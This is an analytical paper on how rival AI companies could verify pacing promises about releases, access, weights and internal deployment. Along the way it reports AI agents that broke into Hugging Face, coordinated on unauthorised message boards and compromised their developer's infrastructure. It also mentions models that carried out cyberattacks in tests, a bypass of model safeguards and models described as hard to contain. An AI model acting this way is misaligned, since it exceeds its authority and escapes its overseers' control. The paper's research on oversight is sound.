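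If a company's obligations begin at general availability, it can postpone them, even indefinitely, by keeping a model labelled experimental. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's list of *Model cards*, Gemini 2.0 Pro was released "as an experimental model only". A company can also avoid obligations by classifying a model as outside their scope. In 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI's reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 on many tests.

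### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards promised with it

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. This time the safety report came out the same day, and Altman announced that the model was the first to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The release date, risk rating and tests were all public. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

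The complaint concerned safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities while OpenAI's staff used it. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and said OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. OpenAI disagreed and told Fortune it was confident it complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

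OpenAI had set out its reading in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating was enough to trigger the safeguards. It said it had meant that they were necessary when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and had relied on substitutes.

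Other parts of the same document point the other way. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre with early access found that the model was still making progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours. Neither observation proves that the model crossed a threshold, because OpenAI had not said where the threshold was. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out the ability because its previous, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

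OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but only after the fact. It conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm, which a full set of safeguards for internal use would have to do. Outsiders know this because OpenAI disclosed it, and a company that disclosed less might have drawn no complaint.

The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was beyond doubt. There was also a dispute over whether the models had reached "Critical". Johnston thought that on a plain reading they had, but he pointed out that the definition refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the break-in were severe enough, as Nolan (2026) reports in *AI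 safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. OpenAI promised a technical report on the incident.

A company can still dispute what a numerical limit covers, even when the limit, the score and the release date are all public. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

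Companies that want their rivals' reactions to enforce a promise would therefore do best to promise a date and specify which models it covers. If they instead promise to wait until safeguards are adequate, they and their rivals need someone to decide what "adequate" means, or they may retaliate over a difference of interpretation.

### Access for selected customers

OpenAI made staged release widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). In February it described the model but published only a much smaller version, out of concern that people would use the full one to produce deceptive text in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Anyone could confirm each step by downloading the file. In the meantime, OpenAI let a few research groups study versions it had not published,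 and outsiders learned from OpenAI which groups these were. The restriction became less useful in August, when two recent graduates of Brown University published a reproduction of the full-sized model.

Companies now usually stage access by customer rather than by model size, and they keep the weights to themselves. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to organisations that would use it for defence. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but not the more than 40 other organisations that received access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) disclosed that many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". Anthropic's own staff had been using it for at least six weeks. The one earlier clue for outsiders was a Fortune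 report in March that Anthropic was testing the model, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It described them by industry in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), including power, water and healthcare, but again did not publish a list. According to 9to5Mac, the Financial Times reported that Samsung and NATO were among them. There are good reasons to withhold the names, since a list of organisations that are repairing their software would show attackers whom to target. But without the names, a competitor can check that the public has no access to a model but not which organisations do.

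A large breach would come to light sooner than a small one. If Anthropic had quietly opened Mythos Preview to every customer, the news would have spread within hours. For smaller breaches, Stigler's arithmetic for secret discounts gives a rough estimate. If each organisation with unauthorised access has a 1 percent chance of revealing it each month, the monthly chance that at least one does is about 87 percent with 200 such organisations, 5 percent with five and 1 percent with one. A promise to limit access is therefore better at preventing a wide release than at preventing a private exception.

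A promise to include someone is easier to check. If a company promises early access to a government testing institute or a competitor's security team and then withholds it, the excluded party knows at once. It can complain publicly, or at least tell the other parties to the agreement. Anthropic's partners included Google, a competitor, which could confirm from its own use that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but might not have known who else had it.

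Governments are the hardest users to count. OpenAI disclosed that US and British government testers had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. Axios reports in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that OpenAI's programme for models with strong cyber skills gives unrestricted access to vetted researchers, companies and "government partners". That phrase could cover a civilian testing laboratory or an intelligence agency. Anthropic said it was still discussing with US officials what Mythos Preview could do in attack and defence. An intelligence agency that used such a model would have good reason to keep it secret, and the developer might be legally barred from disclosing it. An agreement that counted such use as a breach would depend on the developers' honesty.

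Wording can mislead here too. In April, Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. On June 9 it released Fable 5, its first model of the same class for the general public (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). This broke no promise, because Fable 5 was a different model and Anthropic had said from the beginning that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had strong enough safeguards. But only a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built those safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It may have been close to finishing them. Outsiders could date both statements exactly, but they could judge the safeguards only by trying to defeat them.

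Anthropic released a second model, Mythos 5, alongside Fable 5, but for approved users only. Everyone who already had Mythos Preview could switch to it, and Axios reported that Anthropic was working on a programme to admit more vetted users but had no clear timeline. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access to its most capable models, which security teams can apply for. Releasing a public model alongside a restricted one hides less from competitors than the April arrangement did, because anyone can study Fable 5 and get a rough idea of what Mythos 5 can do. Outsiders still can't see who has Mythos 5 or what they do with it.

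Paying customers do not always get answers from the model they chose, either. When Fable 5 detects a potentially dangerous request, it hands over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 (ITPro). OpenAI similarly rerouted some risky GPT-5.3-Codex requests to a weaker model, and required people who often made such requests to verify their identity. Competitors can test these limits from an ordinary account, but so can people who want to misuse the model. The UK AI Security Institute found a general way past OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex with only about ten hours of manual work. A company can therefore keep its promise to restrict a dangerous capability, in the sense of building the barrier it described, even if determined users get past it.

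A company that has promised too much access or granted it too early can take it back, just as it can withdraw a model it launched ahead of schedule. But the reversal is incomplete, because users still know the flaws they found and have the code they wrote, and competitors may have saved enough of the model's answers to help train their own models.

### Weights that anyone can download

A company that promises to keep a model's weights private breaks the promise visibly if it publishes them, because the file appears on a public site and people download it within minutes. They can confirm that they all have the same file by comparing hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from the file that change if anyone alters a single number in it. A disguised copy has a different hash, but its answers or a hidden mark may still reveal its origin. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted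 a model called Miqu, and within days the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an altered, watermarked copy of one of its own models, which an employee of an early customer had leaked.

Publishing weights is permanent, because the developer can delete only its own copy of the file. Other people who hold a copy can train the safeguards out of it. Retaliation can therefore deter a company from publishing weights, but it can't repair the damage afterwards. The earlier algebra changes slightly, because the company makes a single gain instead of earning something extra every month until others find out. If discovery is immediate, the company loses 2 every month afterwards, and the discount factor is 0.95, the threat of that loss would deter any one-off gain worth less than 38. A company with a valuable place in the market would hesitate to publish, but one that was falling behind might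 not, since it has less to lose and giving away a good model hurts the leaders who charge for theirs.

Rivals would also have to retaliate carefully, because publishing their own weights would permanently add to the damage. They could not return to the old arrangement after a period of punishment, as the firms in Green and Porter's model do, because renewed cooperation could protect only models that nobody had yet published.

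Weights can also become public against the developer's will. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan. Competitors could download the files but could not tell from them who had leaked them. A company that wanted to escape a promise could arrange such a leak and deny it. To prevent this, the parties could agree to treat any public appearance of the weights as a breach, whoever caused it. That would give every developer a strong reason to guard its files, but it would sometimes punish the victim of a theft.

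Theft is harder to deal with when the thief keeps the weights secret. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a stolen copy escapes the developer's control entirely, so whoever has it can remove its safety training and use it to automate AI research. Publishing the weights has the same effect, but everyone knows about it. The developer may not know about a successful theft, and its competitors are even less likely to. Competitors are also unlikely to know when a company privately gives weights to a partner or a government. Outsiders can therefore check a promise not to publish weights, but a promise not to share them with anyone is almost as hard to check as a promise about internal conduct.

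A company breaks a promise to publish weights, by contrast, by failing to act, and it can be hard to say when a delay has become a breach. In March 2025 OpenAI said it would release an open-weight model "in the coming months". In June Altman moved the release to later in the summer. In July he postponed it again to allow more safety tests, noting that weights can't be pulled back once they are out, and gave no new date. OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5. Outsiders could see each delay but couldn't tell how much of the time went on safety tests. Since OpenAI had never set a firm date, they had little basis for calling any of the delays a broken promise.

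A company making such a promise also has to specify which model it will publish. It could honour a vague promise by publishing a small or outdated model, or by attaching a licence that forbids most uses. Once the weights are out, though, the developer can't easily exaggerate the model's abilities. In April 2025 Meta advertised the high Chatbot Arena ranking of its new Llama 4 Maverick model, but it had entered an experimental version tuned to please the site's voters. The published version ranked far lower when the site tested it a few days later.

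Agreements to withhold weights bind only the companies that join them, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba regularly publish their models' weights. This doesn't undermine a pact that covers only the very best models, as long as the published models are clearly weaker. But if non-members kept publishing models close to that level, members would lose customers by withholding their weights, and the public could still download comparable models. Members could tell when this point was approaching by testing each new model as it came out.

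### The promises compared

The table lists promises to withhold weights separately from promises to publish them, because breaches of the two look very different. The lags are estimates based on the cases above.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | Detection lag | What stays ambiguous | Can a breach be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to release a model before a date | The launch, the price and the model's performance | Hours for an open launch; about a week for a new model under an old name | Which model counts, and whether a "preview" or an anonymous test is a release | Mostly: the company can withdraw the model |
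| To limit access to selected groups | That the public has no access, and any partners the company names | Hours if access opens to all; weeks, months or never for a private exception | Who the users are, what governments receive, and how well the restrictions work | Partly: the company can end access, but users keep what they made or learned |
| To withhold weights | The file, once someone publishes it | Hours after publication; no limit for a theft or a private transfer | Whether the company published the file or lost it | No |
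| To publish weights | Whether the file is available, and how well the model performs | A day after a fixed deadline; no clear point without one | Which model the company owes, on what licence, and whether it has a good reason for delay | Yes, by publishing late |

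## Internal deployment and why rivals cannot see it

A company that promises to limit how it uses its own models has to say what counts as use. Researchers define internal deployment in different ways, so a company could break a promise under one definition while keeping it under another.

### Four definitions and four cases

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also requires exclusivity, but adds that the system must already be performing tasks and producing value, which excludes a tool that engineers are still building. Meta's similar definition, quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), covers models that only Meta's personnel can use.

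Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drop the requirement that a model be exclusive to its developer. They call a model internally deployed when its developer gives it "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or operating infrastructure. Examples are AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core systems. They argue that for most concerns it does not matter whether customers can use the same model. They use a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that only, or almost only, the developer can use.

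Delaney and colleagues apply the term "internal use" to unreleased models and to public models that staff run with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

The table applies the four definitions to four cases.

| Case | Stix and colleagues | Kwon and Casper | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test | Yes, if staff have access | Not until it does useful work | Not unless it also does privileged tasks | Yes |
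| An unreleased model writing training code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public model with its safeguards removed for staff | Probably, if only staff have that version | Yes, if only staff have that version | Only if it does privileged tasks | Yes |
| A model that will never be released | Yes, if staff have access | Yes, once it does useful work | Only if it does privileged tasks | Yes |

Everyone agrees that using an unreleased model to write training code counts as internal deployment. It is also the most important case for a pacing agreement to cover, because the model's work is used directly to build its successor.

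They disagree about whether testing counts as internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues list model evaluation as a privileged task, but only when the model carries out the evaluation. Delaney and colleagues plainly mean to include testing, since they describe the internal period as weeks or months of safety testing, evaluation and iteration. Requiring that use be exclusively internal causes a further difficulty, because developers often let outside experts test a model before release. Pistillo cites an earlier definition that makes an exception for a few such experts. Whether testing counts matters in practice, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

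Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, with safeguards removed so that they comply with any request, for their staff to use in research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview mentions one. Kwon and Casper treat these versions as typical of internal deployment. Stix and colleagues include prompts and databases in their definition of an AI system, so a staff-only configuration could count as a separate system.

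But a version can easily stop being exclusive. Anthropic explains that Mythos 5, which approved partners can also use, is the same model as the public Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 heavily for coding, work by agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Read literally, the definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors* excludes this use because partners have access too. Charnock and colleagues would include it, as would Delaney and colleagues.

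The same Axios article describes a model that may never be released. In a risk report in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release. Staff were using it heavily, so it counts as internally deployed under every definition. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's report also covered a Model 1, which Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely inside or outside the company. If a model like that sat unused, someone might still steal it, but it would not be used for research, and Charnock and colleagues would not call it internally deployed.

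Their approach has a clear advantage for pacing. A company that had promised only to limit its use of unreleased models could release one, even at a price few customers would pay, and keep using it internally. It is therefore better to define internal deployment as a developer's use of a model for real work inside the company, whether or not outsiders can also use it. The drawback is that outsiders then have to find out what a model is doing, which is even harder than finding out that it exists.

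### Looking for a breach from outside

Customers expose most breaches of a promise about releases. They would not help if two laboratories had each promised not to let an unreleased model write training code and one wanted to check on the other. Kwon and Casper list how outsiders learn about a public system: its arrival on the market, reports from users, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. A system that only its developer uses produces none of these, because all its users are employees and information leaves the company only when somebody there releases it.

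Outsiders also have no published model to examine. A public model has a name, a price and a version that stays the same long enough for them to test it, whereas a model used inside a company may change from week to week. Anthropic saves "snapshots" of its models at various points in training, and Pistillo quotes the company's account of deploying several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation". More and more staff used them over time, so no single day corresponds to a launch.

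The boundaries of a system can also be unclear. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system may call on other AI systems, modify the code they depend on and start training runs that change how later systems behave. Even someone inside the company might find it hard to tell which model wrote a particular piece of training code.

The competitor could try looking at hardware instead. Satellite photographs and electricity consumption roughly indicate a data centre's size, but the same chips can train a model, test it, answer customers' questions and run the company's own agents. A laboratory could move some chips from customers to researchers without changing anything visible from outside. Agents working for a few hundred researchers may also need only a small part of the capacity that serves millions of customers, so a serious breach might be indistinguishable from ordinary changes in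 demand.

Suppose an employee then tells the competitor that researchers have a new model and are using it every day. The company can reply that they are testing it, and may be telling the truth. Giving a coding model real code to write is a good way to test it, and the company can then use that code to train the next model. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many "exploratory versions" it trains and evaluates without intending to release them. Staff could still have used it heavily. Anthropic's documents tend not to separate testing from use clearly. The post *Claude Mythos Preview system card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic cites "testing and early internal use" in explaining that it came to use the model quite broadly, often with greater permissions and less human involvement than it had given earlier models.

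The accused company could clear its name by opening its records, but these contain the research it is trying to protect. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview, which improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend would have predicted. A partner in a pacing agreement would want to know whether AI had done the research behind the jump. Anthropic concluded that it had not. The people involved confirmed in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's admission that this was its most direct evidence but also the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Anthropic may well be right, but a competitor cannot check the evidence.

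Charnock and colleagues note that even a summary breakdown of a company's computing power could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. It could also make the race worse if competitors saw a company move its chips to internal research and felt obliged to do the same.

Outsiders have just as much trouble seeing restraint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* disclosed that the company had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on unreleased models. The pause covered the riskier training environments and lasted several weeks, and some environments were still on hold at the time of writing. A competitor could not have observed this. Companies that can't see one another's restraint may abandon an agreement even when everyone is keeping it.

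### When the company doesn't know either

Sometimes the developer itself is late to discover a problem with how its models are used internally. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, contractors working for Anthropic used some of its models without the filters meant to stop them helping anyone build a biological weapon. Lü (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says there were about 50,000 contractors and explains that a setting meant only for internal use had accidentally switched the filters off. The same setting had also switched off logging, so Anthropic's normal monitoring missed the problem for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

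Anthropic reported the episode in August 2026, fifteen months after it began. Tens of thousands of people used the unfiltered models during that time, but they had little reason to notice unless they asked for something the filters would have blocked. Having many users therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will discover a breach if the users can't recognise it.

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most of the work that its most advanced AI agents do inside the company. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Until a company has records from this kind of monitoring, it can't give a competitor a complete account of its internal use, even if it wants to.

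### Dates in system cards and risk reports

Most of what outsiders know about internal use comes from documents that companies publish when they release or announce a model. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in March 2023, the longest such period any company has disclosed. That figure doesn't separate testing from other work, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

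For GPT-5, released in August 2025, outsiders know only that the internal period lasted at least three weeks, because OpenAI reported that METR had access to the model for that long before the public did. Delaney and colleagues cite this as a sign that internal periods have become shorter, though they acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI may have been testing the model for longer. The comparison with GPT-4 is weak because the six months for GPT-4 cover OpenAI's own use and testing, while the three weeks cover only one outside organisation's access. GPT-5 might have spent just as long inside the company.

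Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. This was its first such review. It announced the model 42 days later, on April 7. Some partners had access earlier, so the 42 days measure only how long the public waited for official confirmation.

The most capable model discussed in Anthropic's February risk report was Claude Opus 4.6. In April, the company described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. A competitor who relied on the February report in the meantime would have had an outdated picture of Anthropic's best model for more than a month.

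Companies don't always give dates for their internal use of a model. Pistillo finds signs in system cards that staff used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before release, but the passages he quotes don't show for how long. Reports not tied to a launch can fill some of the gaps, although they also arrive late. Anthropic's August 14 risk report covered the period up to July 15, so its information was already a month old. Without that report, outsiders might not have heard of Model 2 at all, because Anthropic had no plans to launch it.

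All these disclosures were voluntary in the sense that the companies chose the wording and were not admitting to a broken promise. A company that had promised not to use a model internally before a certain date would be unlikely to report earlier use in its system card.

### Scientific results

A company can also reveal an unreleased model by announcing results obtained with it. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. He had found the proof with an unreleased research version of Claude. OpenAI has used an unreleased model to help produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

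Such results are strong evidence of a model's ability, because other people can check a proof without access to the model. A competitor can conclude that the unreleased model is at least good enough to do this work. But as with OpenAI's Millennium Prize proof in September, the competitor can't tell how long the company has had the model or what else the model does. The company also decides when to publish, and its most useful discoveries may be better ways to train AI, which it would have strong reason to keep secret.

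### Leaks and staff accounts

Journalists sometimes learn of a model before its developer is ready to talk about it, as Fortune did with Mythos Preview in March.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, gives the broadest account from inside the companies. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that such models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment.

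In their replies, neither company denied that the gap existed. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. That delay was another example of restraint that competitors could not have seen for themselves.

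The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but "far more powerful" is vague. In August, Anthropic had called Model 2 a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, and a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Lü gives one of the comparisons behind that judgment: Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a set of 449 research problems from Anthropic's own work, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Either the gap grew considerably between July and November, or the sources were using a different standard. A competitor couldn't tell from the article which was true, how far each company was ahead of its own public models, or what either was using its best model for.

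### The Hugging Face incident

Accidents can expose conduct that a company did not plan to discuss. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on July 9, 2026. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role before the end of the month. Few other internal events have become public so quickly, and this one did mainly because the agents reached another company's computers.

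The public then learned much more than it usually does about an unreleased model. Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised. According to Redwood Research, GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also use, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity, so almost all the rest must have come from the internal prototype.

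The investigators looked almost entirely at data from July 7 to 13. But in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13. Outsiders therefore learned of the break-in within weeks, but they learned of related behavior inside the company only after two or three months, and might never have learned of it without the break-in.

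OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to limit the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. This limit matters for a pacing agreement because the investigation did not cover how much research OpenAI's staff had been doing with the prototype.

Outsiders learn of harm that stays inside a company only if the company discloses it. Anthropic disclosed in June that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Outsiders are even less likely to notice when a model quietly speeds up a company's research, because nothing goes wrong that would give them a reason to investigate.

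### How likely is discovery?

The known delays, six months for GPT-4 and 42 days for Mythos Preview, are both within the nine months allowed for discovery in the earlier worked example. But in both cases the developer itself provided the date. Both delays would have been too long if a secret lead had weakened retaliation enough to cut the limit to one month.

The rate of unplanned disclosures is the better guide for a company that wants to hide what it is doing. The best-known cases between January and November 2026 were Fortune's report about Anthropic in March, the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI in July and the Axios report about both companies in November. Counting the Axios report once for each company gives four disclosures in 22 company-months, or about one per company every five and a half months. Only the Hugging Face incident revealed in any detail what the models were doing, which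 is one disclosure in 22 company-months. The count is crude because it leaves out smaller leaks and 2026 was an unusually eventful year.

The paper suggests that competitors have perhaps a 10 to 25 percent chance each month of learning that a company has a much stronger unreleased model. Their monthly chance of learning that the company is using it for a prohibited kind of research is probably lower, between 1 and 5 percent. Even 5 percent is below the roughly 8 percent a month that the same example required.

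The estimated chance of discovery could change with the wording of the promise. If a company promised that nobody would use a new model for any work before its release, every employee who opened the model would recognise the breach, and the chance of discovery might rise to one in ten or more. A promise that AI would do no more than a certain share of the research would be much safer to break, because only the few people who see the company-wide totals would know. A company that intended to cheat could also limit the model to a small team and describe the work as an evaluation.

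## Whether limits on releases push the race inside companies

Suppose the leading AI companies agree to delay their next launches by six months, and all of them do. Anyone can confirm that they kept the promise, but it may have done nothing to slow AI development. The argument runs as follows:

1. A strong model helps its developer build the next one, even if the developer never sells it.
2. A limit on releases leaves that benefit in place and may free computing power for research.
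3. Rivals can't see how a company uses its models internally.
4. An agreement that covers only releases may therefore leave the race running, or speed it up, while everyone appears to be keeping it.

If a company keeps using its new model as it would have anyway, the race continues at the same speed. It speeds up only if the company puts extra computing power into research and doesn't later lose as much computing power because of lower sales.

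### A delayed launch in numbers

Suppose a hypothetical company uses 60 units of computing power to serve customers and 40 for research. If it delays a launch that would have used 15 of the 60 units and moves those 15 to research, its research computing rises from 40 units to 55, an increase of 37.5 percent.

The delay also reduces revenue. Suppose customers pay $5 for every $3 the company spends on computing power to serve them. The 60 units then bring in enough revenue to pay for 100, and the 15 units account for a quarter of that revenue. Also suppose that every dollar of lost revenue eventually comes out of the budget for computing power, and that research takes 40 percent of the cut, its usual share. The table shows the effect of each month of delay.

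| Revenue lost | Research units gained during the delay | Research units lost later | Net effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | +15 |
| 25% | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| 37.5% | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 20 | −5 |

On these assumptions, the delay reduces total research computing only if it costs the company more than 37.5 percent of its revenue. If the company took the whole cut out of research, a loss of 15 percent would be enough. Even then, the extra research computing would come before the cut, and a company in a race may care more about research it can do this spring than about research it must give up next year.

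Real companies may divide their computing power differently. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, roughly the reverse of the example's split. If a company had 60 units in research and 40 serving customers, moving 15 of the 40 to research would increase research computing by only 25 percent. Research would also bear 60 percent of any later cut in computing power, so losing the revenue from those 15 units would cancel the gain exactly.

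But that result holds only if the company pays for its computing power out of revenue. By the same estimates, Anthropic had about $9.7 billion in expenses and $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025, so investors covered more than half its costs. A company in that position can lose sales for a while without buying fewer chips.

### How well the premises hold up

There is good evidence that strong models speed up their developers' research, but the size of the speedup is uncertain. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

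These figures measure activity, and OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with them. Agents still did very little high-level planning. In more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once. OpenAI also says computing power is a bottleneck that may become more important. A company limited by computing power would have a use for any chips freed by a delayed launch.

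An unreleased model helps a company only to the extent that it is better than the models its researchers could use anyway. If it is only slightly better than the last public model, the company gains little by keeping it inside. The company also gives up what it would have learned from customers, who find faults and uses that its own staff miss.

The best evidence that computing power moves when a restriction blocks its original use comes from OpenAI. On August 7, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. In the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the drop, and these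 figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concludes that computing power under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

This restriction applied to internal work, not to a launch, and the figures cover one week at one company. They show chips moving between research projects, while the argument about launches depends on chips moving from customers to researchers. A delay may also free fewer chips than the example assumes, because customers keep using the old model. Some restrictions do reduce research. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. That restriction applied to the training system itself, so teams could not avoid it by switching to another model.

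The claim that rivals can't see internal use is the best supported. On the estimate above, they have only a 1 to 5 percent chance each month of discovering a prohibited kind of research. Willison noticed that OpenAI's AI spending per researcher had jumped in late July. Writing in September, about six weeks after the jump, he could still only guess that staff had gained access at that time to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

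### Lost sales, investors and staff

The most obvious objection is that companies can't afford to delay releases. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, attributes the slowdown partly to model quality, since users disliked several recent versions of Claude and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. A company that delays a launch when its competitors don't can expect its growth to slow too.

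If all the leading companies delay together, however, customers have no better model to switch to, so each company loses less. A pacing agreement would therefore bring about the kind of delay that leaves companies most able to pay for extra research.

Some companies can also afford to wait before releasing a model. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Losing a quarter of its third-quarter revenue would have cost it a little over $4 billion, about 3 percent of that cash. It couldn't absorb such losses indefinitely, since it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. But it would have to pay for those chips whether or not it released a model, and it would be unlikely to leave them idle.

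Investors may want launches, but they have also put money into the research. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning building AI that improves itself, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Shareholders who accept that plan might tolerate a delayed launch if the delay speeds up the research. Those who don't would find it hard to force a launch, because the founders hold a special class of shares that largely keeps them in control.

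Staff may want their work released, but those who doubt that the strongest models are safe may not. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit first. Pressure from staff could therefore favour holding a model back, at least while employees have those doubts.

Companies also have a competitive reason to hold models back. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use those models too. They cite Anthropic's measures against distillation (training one model on another's answers) and its decision to revoke OpenAI's access to Claude. A limit on releases would give a company an excuse to withhold models it already had reason to withhold. It would also slow the competitors that had hoped to use those models, so the leader's advantage could grow even if the industry moved no faster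 overall. Competitors that fell further behind would have less power to retaliate if the leader broke the agreement.

Limits on releases still reduce misuse by outsiders, since criminals can't use a model to break into computers if they have no access to it. That may justify a limit even if it doesn't slow research at all, but it becomes a problem if companies or governments count the limit as a slowdown. A delay of a few months, shared by companies with ample capital, would probably move some computing power into research and is unlikely to reduce total computing power. A delay of several years might well reduce the total, because even Anthropic's cash would run short.

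### Safety requirements tied to a launch

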